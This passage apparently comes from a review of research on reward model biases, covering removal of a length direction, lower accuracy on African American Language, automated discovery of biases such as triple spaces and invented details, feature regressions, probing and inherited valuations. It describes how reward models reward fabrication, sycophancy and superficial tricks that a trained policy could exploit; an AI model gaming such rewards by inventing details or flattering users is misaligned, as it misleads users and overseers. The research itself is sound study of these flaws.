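If a valuation were a separate component of the score, developers could simply take it out. The linear correction is a direct test of this. A typical reward model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers h, then computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w·h + b. Fein and colleagues averaged h over padded answers, subtracted the average over concise ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents length. They then removed it:

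h′ = h − α(p·h)p, and therefore r′ = r − α(p·h)(w·p)

The correction lowers each response's reward according to how much of the feature the response has (p·h) and how heavily the model weights that feature (w·p). At α = 1, the correction removes the direction completely.

The method worked well for length in the DeBERTa model. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. For sycophancy, the researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. This makes sense if users are often right, because "agrees with the user" and "is correct" would then overlap inside the network.

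Even the confidence direction apparently carried useful information along with the bias. In another test, Fein and colleagues appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the models favoured high confidence when they had the answer right. For one Skywork model, the correction at α = 1 raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but at α = 1.5 the correlation fell to almost zero. For another, the correction at α = 1 lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13.

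Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained the reward model. They took pairs from the training data, rewrote the rejected response to contain more of a feature, and trained the model to score the rewritten version below the preferred response. Miscalibration fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. A rise that small could be chance, but we would also expect miscalibration to rise when training removes a preference that people share.

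Two other corrections from 2026 leave most of the reward model unchanged. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with five features of style, including length and bold type. Their method, CIRM, sets these neurons, under 2% of the total, to their median values. The effects were mostly tiny. Where the better response was shorter, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 89.4% in one model and from 77.9% to 78.0% in the other. Where the better response had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell in both. A crude length penalty raised the second model's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% where the better response was shorter, but lowered it by 1.7 points where the better response was longer. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids such trade-offs but, judging by these figures, this is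 largely because it changes very little.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the final weights w. It uses natural differences between responses and controlled rewrites to train a second network that represents attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy as separate numbers. An extra term absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, which RATE handles by rewriting twice. The method then reduces the component of w along the direction that varies with each attribute, and selects which reductions to apply to a new dataset.

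This correction made a bigger difference, raising accuracy across five reward models by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. The 18-point gain was on pairs where style conflicts with human preference, and it raised accuracy from 33% to 51%, about chance. On new data, the number representing an attribute had an average correlation of 0.55 with the attribute itself. So Liu and colleagues can weaken a valuation without retraining the whole model, but they have not removed it cleanly. Together, these corrections suggest that a valuation is easiest to remove when it has little to do with quality, so length in a mathematics answer should be easier to remove than agreement with the user.

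### African American Language

The same approach can test for social preferences, such as a preference for one dialect over another. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 reward models score African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, and what the paper calls White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 non-code items from RewardBench and translated the prompts and responses into AAL, using grammar and spelling rules that AAL speakers had checked.

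All 17 models were less accurate on the translated items, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asked for the PIN of their partner's iPhone. A model preferred the refusal in mainstream English, but in AAL it preferred the response that gave out a PIN.

Dialect may not be the cause of a drop in accuracy. InternLM2-20B lost 8 points when Wu and colleagues paraphrased RewardBench items, but only 4 in the dialect test. To show that AAL in particular causes the drop, researchers would need to compare it with an equally large change that has no social meaning.

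Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same response in the two varieties. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d). This held even when the prompt was in AAL, so the models reward replying to an AAL speaker in mainstream English. But the translation rules also change spelling, and AAL speakers rated the output of the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Reward models give lower scores to text with typos. In an example from Reber and colleagues, FsfairX, one of the 17 models, gave a film review −7.6, then −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it and corrected the misspellings. The models may therefore be penalising what looks like bad spelling.

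Pairs written by people gave mixed results. People had rewritten 2,365 African American Language (AAL) texts, mostly from Twitter, in mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. The models had to score these texts with an empty prompt, which is an unusual input, so the researchers rely more on the RewardBench items.

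The conflict could also arise because rewriting itself lowers the score. In the RewardBench pairs, the mainstream version is the original and the AAL version is the rewrite. In most of the human-written pairs, it is the other way round. The original tended to win in both sets, strongly in the first and slightly in the second. Comparing the AAL versions with their translations back into mainstream English, as RATE does, would test this explanation.

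As with lists, a preference for mainstream replies isn't necessarily a bias. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English. Lower accuracy is harder to excuse, because users who write in AAL presumably want the better answer as much as anyone else.

### Does any rewrite change only one thing?

Making an answer longer always changes something else, because the extra words have to add information, repeat what is already there or spell out more steps. Vagueness is also hard to isolate. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues give, the vague answer consists of labelled points, while the specific one is in paragraphs. Their reward models strongly favour structure, so part of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists.

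Sometimes the feature doesn't apply. Reber and colleagues found that a neutral question about folding clothes has no sentiment to reverse, but GPT-4o still produced a version about clothes being "annoyingly the same size". They read samples to check for such cases and used only datasets where the feature made sense.

Their main reply to the objection is that a rewrite doesn't have to be perfect as long as its errors cancel. One experiment partly tested this. They gradually changed a dataset so that helpful answers were increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores kept rising, while RATE's stayed nearly constant. However, this experiment wouldn't reveal an error the rewriter makes in only one direction, such as the summary in the invented example, because that error would be the same in every version of the dataset.

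They also accept that words like "helpful" are ambiguous and that a different instruction to the rewriter measures a different feature. That is reasonable, but it narrows the conclusion, because a result about "length" is really about what GPT-4o does when asked for a longer answer. This may partly explain why the findings on length disagree. RATE found a smaller effect than naive comparisons did, Bharadwaj and colleagues' models chose the longer version in 60% of pairs, and several of Fein and colleagues' models gave padded mathematics lower scores. The studies also used different reward models, so the wording of the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

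Human votes on the same pairs offer better protection. If a vague answer is also a list, the voters saw the list too. When they choose one version and the reward model chooses the other, the disagreement is real, even if it's unclear which feature caused it. The cause still matters to a developer, because training against vagueness won't help much if the model was responding to the list.

Swapping a pronoun or adding a fixed hedge avoids most of the difficulty of changing only one feature, because the exact change is easy to see. But few features of interest can be changed by editing a single phrase. Someone also has to suspect a feature before testing it, so some researchers now generate hypotheses automatically.

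## Finding preferences nobody thought to test for

Researchers tested length, flattery and confident wording because they already suspected that reward models favored them. Few would have suspected triple spaces between words, but Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading reward model often scores a response higher when the response contains them. They had a language model propose the features to test. Other researchers have looked for features that correlate with high scores across a whole preference dataset, or examined the reward model's internal activity.

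### Regressing scores on labelled features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, worked with Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values that the dataset is supposed to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident. The researchers then fitted a regression to the reward scores:

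r(t) = αᵢ + Σ β(τ) · t(τ) + error

Here t(τ) is 1 if the text t has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't. Each pair i has its own constant αᵢ, which absorbs the free constant c(x). The coefficient β(τ), called the "feature imprint", is the number of points by which a text with the feature outscores one without it when the other listed features are equal.

Revel and colleagues compared two OpenAssistant reward models, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus Anthropic's. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both models' scores span about 14 or 15 points, so a change of scale doesn't explain the shift. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 2.09 means raters would choose the harmless text about 89% of the time.

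Training on Anthropic's data raised agreement with the raters from 57% to 74% of pairs. The second model still scored the rejected text higher in the other 26%, including 8% that the first model had ordered correctly. Some of these errors may be the raters' own. Where GPT-4 Turbo rated the two texts differently on helpfulness or harmlessness, its ratings agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong.

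An imprint of 2.09 doesn't show that harmlessness caused the higher scores, because the regression holds only the listed features equal. If the reward model responds to something that isn't on the list, then

estimated imprint = true effect + (effect of the unlisted feature) × (how much more common it is in texts with the listed one)

Suppose a reward model gives no weight to harm but adds 3 points whenever a response recommends professional help. If 70% of the harmless responses do so and none of the harmful ones do, the regression gives harmlessness an imprint of 0 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Revel and colleagues also dropped any feature that the others predicted with an R² above 0.8. This is standard practice, but the regression then attributes a dropped feature's effect to the features that resemble it.

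The labels are another weak point. The researchers found that some changed when a different language model did the labelling. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 73% of pairs as showing no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, so the imprints of these two features depend on the remaining 27%.

A small rewriting experiment came closer to a causal test. Mistral 7B reworded 1% of the pairs, and the reward model's agreement with raters fell to 71%. Of the five features the researchers tracked, only sentiment significantly predicted new errors. The odds of an error rose by 12% or 13% when the preferred text became less positive or the rejected one more positive. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect, despite its imprint of 0.81. However, a sample of about 1,600 pairs could easily miss a modest effect.

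Regression makes it easy to test many features on existing data. But someone still had to list the 19 features, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't search systematically for spoiler features.

### Having a language model propose the features

Wang and colleagues removed the list. They studied Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which led RewardBench 2 at the time, and ran a separate search for each of 20 topics:

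1. Six open language models answer prompts on one topic, such as conspiracy theories, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share.
3. Another language model rewrites answers to add each feature. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better.
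4. The program keeps the features that raise the score most and that Claude likes least, asks for variations on them and repeats the test.

The search that led to triple spaces began with one answer that contained a typo. Adding spelling errors lowered the score by 0.40 on average, and repeating words, a variation on this, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

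For questions about events that never happened, the search proposed adding an unsourced quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they tested invented details in general. These raised the score by 2.52 on average, but Claude preferred the invented version in only 16% of comparisons. A language model trained on such scores would be rewarded for making things up convincingly.

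In this method, a bias is a feature that the reward model scores higher and Claude judges worse, so the result depends on Claude's judgment. One of the 17 candidates that reached the final test was advising a user to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory was causing them distress, which doesn't seem like a fault. The first round of proposals can also only pick up features that appear in some of the sampled answers. Later variations can go beyond these, as the search did with triple spaces. When the researchers planted preferences in a reward model, the first round found them most reliably if a good share of the answers had the preferred feature and a good share didn't.

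He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to do the explaining. It reads a prompt with a higher-scoring response yᴴ and a lower-scoring one yᴸ, then names behaviours that might account for the gap. To test a proposed behaviour m, another language model adds it to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if both scores move as predicted:

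r(x, yᴸ with m added) > r(x, yᴸ) and r(x, yᴴ with m removed) < r(x, yᴴ)

The explainer first learned from explanations written by GPT-4o. The researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer explanations that passed both tests over ones that didn't. They evaluated it on three reward models, using 300 new response pairs for each model and three explanations per pair. Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

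Some useless explanations will pass both tests by chance, because any change in score counts, however small. If an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% of them will pass, and these figures should be compared with that rate rather than with zero. The true rate could be higher, since cutting something out of a good answer probably tends to make it worse. A natural baseline would be the pass rate for random edits like those He and colleagues made to check the quality of their rewriting.

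A judge who saw only two responses and an explanation from the best explainer for FsfairX, one of the three reward models, could identify the higher-scoring response 92% of the time. But only 48% of that explainer's proposals passed the two-way test. An explanation can therefore describe a real difference between two responses without identifying what caused the gap in their scores.

Explanations that pass the test can also be wrong. In one example, the prompt was "Why are waves always on land?" and the proposed behaviour was asking the user which kind of wave they meant. Adding this question to the poor answer raised its score by 2.47 points, but the edit also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. Removing the clarifying question from the good answer, a cleaner edit, lowered its score by only 0.31.

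To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 response pairs and kept the explanations that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human raters. For RM-Mistral-7B, they merged these into six suspected biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They added suspected biases to rejected responses and retrained the reward models to score the altered responses below the preferred ones. As a control, they retrained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks.

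| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data produced more than half of each gain. But on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the improvement in FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. The second result is some evidence that the suspected biases were real, though it doesn't show which of them mattered.

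### Looking inside the reward model

The score r = w·h + b depends on a response only through h, the reward model's internal list of numbers. Huo, Wang and colleagues tested what information h contains in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025). Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each of the six, they froze the reward model and trained a simple classifier to predict a response's label from h.

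In the easier version, with two labels per dimension, the reward models averaged between 71% and 80%. Language models never trained as reward models averaged between 69% and 75%, so much of the information was evidently there before reward training. Harmlessness is the clearest exception, where the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 80% and a reward model built on Llama 3.1 reached 91%.

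Some of the scores may not reflect any information in h. Five reward models of different sizes and families all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers predicted the more common label every time.

Even a successful classifier shows only that information is present, and the score may not use it. If the weight w·p on a direction p is zero, a classifier can predict complexity perfectly from that direction even though complexity has no effect on the score. Fein and colleagues' length correction is stronger evidence, because removing the length direction changed the scores.

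Huo and colleagues also propose a way to see which dimensions a particular score relies on. They group the representations of labelled responses into clusters and measure how close a new response lies to each one. If it lies close to the harmlessness clusters, they infer that the score relies on harmlessness. However, two representations can be close together and still differ along the direction of w, the only direction that affects the score.

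A sparse autoencoder needs no list of dimensions. It is a second network that learns to rebuild h as a sum of many directions dⱼ, with only a few active for any one text. If h ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ, then

r ≈ Σ aⱼ(w·dⱼ) + a constant

and each term gives one direction's contribution to the score. Somebody still has to work out what each direction represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. He and colleagues cite two papers that apply the method to reward models, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* and *SAFER*. Wang and colleagues tried it as well, looking for undesirable features that raise the score. They found it "not as fruitful" but still consider it viable.

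Probing is still useful for ArmoRM, even though its 19 ratings already have names. Each name describes what the developers trained the rating to predict, but the rating may respond to other things as well. In an informal audit that was not peer reviewed, the results depended heavily on the test data. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, only the readability rating reached the audit's threshold of picking the preferred response 65% of the time. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 ratings reached it, and 18 did on overall comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer2.

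A rating can fail that threshold and still do better than chance. The depth rating, for example, was right 61% of the time, which is well above chance with 800 pairs. A rating can also fail and still measure what it is named for. The verbosity rating picked the preferred response in only 39% of the Anthropic pairs, but it picked the more verbose response in 95% of pairs chosen to differ mainly in verbosity. It measures verbosity well, but raters often don't want more verbosity. The helpfulness rating's 43% may have a similar explanation, because in some Anthropic pairs raters chose the less harmful response, which may well be a refusal.

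### How many discoveries are luck?

Wang and colleagues tried 320 features in each search. If none had a real effect and each was tested at the usual 5% level, about 16 would appear significant by chance. The search also keeps the largest effects it finds, so its estimates of their size will tend to be too high.

The researchers therefore tested up to ten survivors from each search on prompts that the search hadn't used. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of features tested. With ten features, each needs an uncorrected p-value below 0.005. They didn't have to correct for all 320 features, because the new prompts played no part in choosing the ten.

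A manual check left 17 candidates from seven topics. A final test on another unseen set of prompts, at a threshold of 0.01, confirmed 10 of them for both the reward model and Claude. Fewer than one of the 17 would be expected to pass by chance. The other seven were not confirmed even though they had already passed a strict test, so one round of confirmation was not enough.

Revel and colleagues also used a Bonferroni correction for their 19 features, but it helps little. With 160,800 pairs, even a trivial imprint can be statistically significant, and correcting for chance doesn't remove the influence of features they didn't list.

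RewardExplainer's findings are more likely to be due to chance. If useless explanations pass the two-way test 25% of the time, the chance that at least one of three passes on a given pair is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. A bias found this way needs testing on many new pairs before anyone treats it as a property of the reward model.

To confirm a preference, researchers need new prompts, and they have to fix the wording of the feature and the direction of its effect before they see the new scores, as Wang and colleagues did with invented details. They also need more than one rewriting model. If a rewriter always tidies the text when it adds a feature, it will do so on the new prompts too, and the false result will replicate. Wang and colleagues used rewriters from three companies for this reason.

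The new prompts also limit how far the conclusion extends. On 512 varied prompts, the Skywork model favoured bold type but not lists. When users asked for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. A test on more how-to prompts would confirm that preference, even though the model doesn't favour lists in general.

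## Where the valuations come from

A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" could have learned to do so in three ways. Raters may have preferred responses that valued freedom, which is the only one of the three that developers intend. The word may also have appeared mostly in responses that raters preferred for some other reason, such as better writing. Or the base model may have treated "freedom" as the better answer before it was trained on any preference pairs.

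Researchers can partly separate these sources by changing one thing at a time. If two base models learn from the same preference pairs and still disagree, the pairs can't explain the disagreement. If one base model is trained separately on two datasets, any difference between the resulting reward models must come from the data, but it could reflect either the raters' judgments or which examples they happened to judge. To tell which, researchers have to ask people to judge controlled pairs. Valuations that all reward models share are the hardest to trace, because base models also learn from largely the same internet text.

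### Agency and communion in ten reward models

In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues used the same ten reward models as in their token search. They chose words for agency, such as "success" and "capability", and words for communion, such as "love" and "friends", from a psychologists' dictionary. The dictionary lists word stems, which the researchers completed by hand because an automatic search would have matched the stem "win" to "winter". The main text gives the number of words as 263, but an appendix describes a list of 162 nouns. For each model and each of the 54 versions of the question, they calculated the median rank of the words in each category.

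The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed for questions about the worst thing. The two families differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks follow a normal distribution, a random result from the higher-ranking family would outrank one from the other about 61% of the time, so the families overlap a good deal.

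The Llama-based models favour agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

The researchers also tested 2,040 words from a dictionary of five moral concerns. In the positive frame, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed in the negative frame, so the other four differences are much weaker evidence of a valuation.

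The ten models come from a leaderboard, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment. Size could explain part of the difference, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the developer Ray2333's small models, which learned from the same preference data, also put "love" first if they're based on Gemma and "freedom" first if they're based on Llama.

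### The same split before reward training

If reward models inherit the difference from the language models they are built on, those language models should already show it. Christian and colleagues therefore asked the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) the same 54 questions. For each model, they ranked 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies by how likely the model was to produce them next. Llama again ranked agency words higher, Gemma again ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for the negative questions.

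Instruction-tuned models have usually had some preference training of their own, so this result alone doesn't show that the difference began in pretraining. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's and Meta's pretrained-only versions, which is better evidence of a pretraining origin. That still doesn't identify the cause, since the two families differ in architecture and vocabulary as well as pretraining data.

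The statistics make the result look more general than it is. The interaction was very strong, with F(1, 208) = 58.3 for the instruction-tuned models and 43.2 for the pretrained ones. The 208 degrees of freedom match 216 medians (54 questions × 2 categories × 2 models) minus 8 estimated averages, so the test appears to treat the questions as independent observations, even though all 54 are rewordings of one question. The tiny p-values are not evidence that the result holds for other questions. The comparison also includes only one model from each family.

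### A reward computed from two language models

Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between the two language models as an implicit reward, using the formula behind DPO:

r₁→₂(x, y) = (1/β) · log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x)

This is the reward that would turn language model π₁ into π₂ in KL-penalised training, provided both models give every shared token a nonzero probability.

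The formula runs into trouble with rare tokens, because a ratio can be enormous even when both probabilities are negligible. The researchers solved this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Writing p for a token's probability under π₁ and q for its probability under π₂,

mixture-weighted log ratio = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The numbers in this table are invented.

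| Token | p | q | Log ratio | Mixture-weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| freedom | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| a code fragment | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 18.42 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

The raw log ratio ranks the code fragment far above every other answer, although neither model would ever give it. Weighting reduces its score to almost zero. But the weighted score isn't strictly a reward, because training π₁ on it wouldn't produce π₂. It also favors common answers, so a word whose probability doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 outscores one whose probability rises tenfold from 0.001 to 0.01.

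To check the measure, the researchers made a version of Gemma with a known change. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about the greatest thing with ten words for authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". On nine held-out questions, the altered model always answered with one of the ten words. The researchers then tried eight ways of scoring the difference between the altered model and the original. With the same conversation format as in training, four of the eight, including the mixture-weighted ratio, ranked all ten words in the top ten. With a different format, the mixture-weighted ratio tied for best with a version that weights by q alone, although the paper's main text says that it outperformed every other measure. The researchers chose the mixture because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

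This test was rather easy. The altered model gave almost nothing but the ten words, so listing its most probable answers would presumably have found them too. The test shows that the measure excludes junk tokens, but not that it can detect a subtle difference in values.

Applied to the real models, the measure gave "Freedom" the highest score for the change from Gemma to Llama (0.504) among the 85,517 tokens in both vocabularies. "Love" had the second-lowest (−0.386), just above the double asterisk that marks bold type. Nobody had selected these words in advance, so the contrast between freedom and love is among the largest differences between the two models' answers to this question.

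Other high-scoring tokens include "Cur", "Lib" and "Wis", which are probably the beginnings of "curiosity", "liberty" and "wisdom". "Har" also scored high for Llama and may be the start of "harmony", a communion word. Such fragments are a weakness of comparing models token by token, because leaving them out of the count could make Llama look more inclined towards agency than it is.

The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The researchers conclude that the effect may be getting stronger, but larger models could also just be more certain of their favourite answer. When the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model was compared with increasingly large Gemma models, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 to 0.83 to 1.29. Llama's probabilities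 didn't change, so Gemma's probability for "Freedom" must have fallen. That would happen if the larger Gemma models kept the same order of preference but put nearly all their probability on "Love".

### Training two base models on the same data

The best evidence for inheritance comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), and trained both with the same preference pairs, loss function and settings. They used Skywork's dataset of about 77,000 pairs and samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used each saved copy to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing" question.

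With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". Since the data and settings were identical, the remaining gap must come from the base models.

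It is less clear that the gap had reached a natural limit. The models went through the data twice, at 16 pairs per step, and finished the first pass at about step 4,800. The gap levelled off shortly before then. The second half of the run repeated the same pairs, so it can't show how fresh data would have affected the gap.

Fresh data seems to help, since the gap was smaller in models trained on more pairs. The researchers estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the data made little difference. Models trained on more pairs also trained for more steps, but extra steps on repeated Skywork data hadn't reduced the gap, so the new pairs probably explain the improvement. The 100,000 figure is uncertain because it seems to rest on one run per setting and one question.

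The first of two exceptions was a reward model built on Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, which favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data and may have widened. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 pairs. However, a category's median rank can evidently be a poor guide to the highest-ranked answers, since the Qwen-based model's top tokens don't look especially communal. At the end of the Skywork run they were "Create", "Learning", "help", "Creators" and a fragment of "merchantability".

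The second exception was Ray2333's pair of models, which still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developer had added a regulariser, an extra training term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that it may also preserve the base model's valuations. Testing this would require training the same models on the same data without the regulariser.

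The training runs also help explain why Ray2333's Gemma-based model scored the obscure word "sonder" near the top of its vocabulary. In the researchers' own Gemma-based model, "sonder" was already the top token after 1,000 steps, or about 16,000 pairs. Hardly any of those pairs can have contained the word, so its high score probably comes from Gemma.

Researchers don't yet know how a base model's probabilities turn into reward scores. The base model may supply a default where the raters' judgments don't determine a ranking. Few preference pairs compare "freedom" with "love", so either ordering of the two words fits the data, and little in training would change the one the base model started with. This would explain why more data narrows the gap, and it would also fit the higher scores of common words. If this is right, an inherited valuation doesn't necessarily conflict with what raters think,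 because they may never have been asked about it.

### Inherited skills and habits of politeness

Reward models also inherit skills from their base models. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on two preference datasets. Skywork's pairs helped more with safety, and the other dataset helped more with factual accuracy, but in mathematics the base model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat ones built on Llama models ten times as large, and Qwen's instruction-tuned models are also strong at mathematics. If base models pass on mathematical ability, they probably pass on some of their other tendencies too.

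*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in trained language models. In one of the study's stories, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted. The model chose among eight replies, such as saying the cake was "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both.

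The researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on each of two preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led the models to give more weight to information, and training on Anthropic's dataset led them to give more weight to kindness. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did with every dataset and method, and the two models' overall profiles didn't converge during training.

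This is weaker evidence about reward models than it first appears. The KL penalty keeps a language model close to its starting point, so we should expect some of the original difference to survive. Ordinary reward model training has no such penalty, so inheritance there is more surprising. One of Murthy and colleagues' measures, the balance between honesty and kindness that a model tries to project, did converge under PPO, perhaps because all the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM.

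### Two regressions on similarity between models

Christian and colleagues report two seemingly conflicting figures for how well the similarity between reward models can be predicted. According to their 2026 paper, the choice of base model alone accounts for 27% of the variance in how similarly the ten models rank tokens. A regression in their 2025 paper accounted for 80%, but the base model played only a small part in it.

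Both regressions predict Kendall's τ, the agreement between two models' rankings. The first uses only whether the models share a base model, so its coefficient also reflects everything that tends to go along with the base model, such as size and developer. The second adds how close the two models are on the RewardBench leaderboard. Closeness in rank had a coefficient of 0.69, and a shared base model 0.05. With size and developer also included, the evidence for a separate effect of the base model was weak (p < .10).

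The base model may still matter a lot. A model's position on the leaderboard doesn't cause it to rank tokens as it does, since both result from the base model, the data and the training. The three large Gemma-based models were 2nd, 3rd and 5th on the leaderboard, and the three models built on Llama 3.1 were 10th, 11th and 12th. Holding rank constant therefore removes part of the effect that the regression is supposed to measure.

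The regression may also have included comparisons of models with themselves, which would have made closeness in rank predict the correlations well almost automatically. Closeness equals 1/(1 + the difference in rank), so it is 0.5 for neighbours and reaches 1 only when a model is paired with itself, and a model's correlation with itself is also 1. Even without self-comparisons, ten models give only 45 distinct pairs, and each model appears in nine of them, so ordinary p-values are too low. The training runs are much better evidence because the researchers changed only the base model.

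### What reward models memorise from their data

The preference data may also affect the valuations. Ray2333's two small models have different base models, Llama and Gemma, but both scored words for minority groups very low. This suggests that their shared training data influenced the scores, although the two base models could also have this tendency in common.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for accidental patterns in two datasets. In PRISM, with about 58,000 preference pairs, the responses came from 21 language models. In the other, which they call COMMUNITY, with about 137,000 pairs, all the responses to a prompt came from the same model. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 of these and missing from the other five. They could then calculate

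memorisation = average P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) when the pair was in the training data − the same average when it was not

Suppose the reward models give the rater's choice a probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.93 without it. Memorisation is the difference, only 0.02, because the models have learned a general rule that covers this case. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.35, their general rule predicts the wrong answer, and they get the pair right only because they were trained on it.

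The researchers then labelled each response with 84 features and tested which of them predicted memorisation. In PRISM, an especially important predictor was which language model wrote the response. The reward models had learned to give higher scores to the styles of certain language models, and they did badly on new pairs in which the rater had rejected a response from one of those models. This may partly explain the weak correlations that Fein and colleagues found between reward scores and language models' styles. They suggest that reward models may come to reward the styles of the models that wrote their training data.

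Reward models favour certain language models' styles partly because the raters tended to prefer those models. A reward model that can recognise a strong language model's writing has a useful clue to quality. The clue fails when the strong model gives a bad answer, or when the reward model judges text from a model that wasn't in the data.

In COMMUNITY, memorisation was high for pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English proficiency or topics, and concluded that the reward models memorised an artefact of how the dataset was collected. But the same result would appear if these people had different preferences that a reward model couldn't predict from everyone else's, in which case it would be memorising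 real judgments. Since education and recruitment wave almost coincide, this dataset can't separate the two explanations.

The reward models also relied too much on simple rules. They predicted raters' choices well when the preferred response was longer or complied with the request, but they had to memorise many cases where raters preferred a shorter response or a refusal. The models learned these rules from the judgments of raters, who often do prefer long and compliant answers, but applied them in cases where raters would not.

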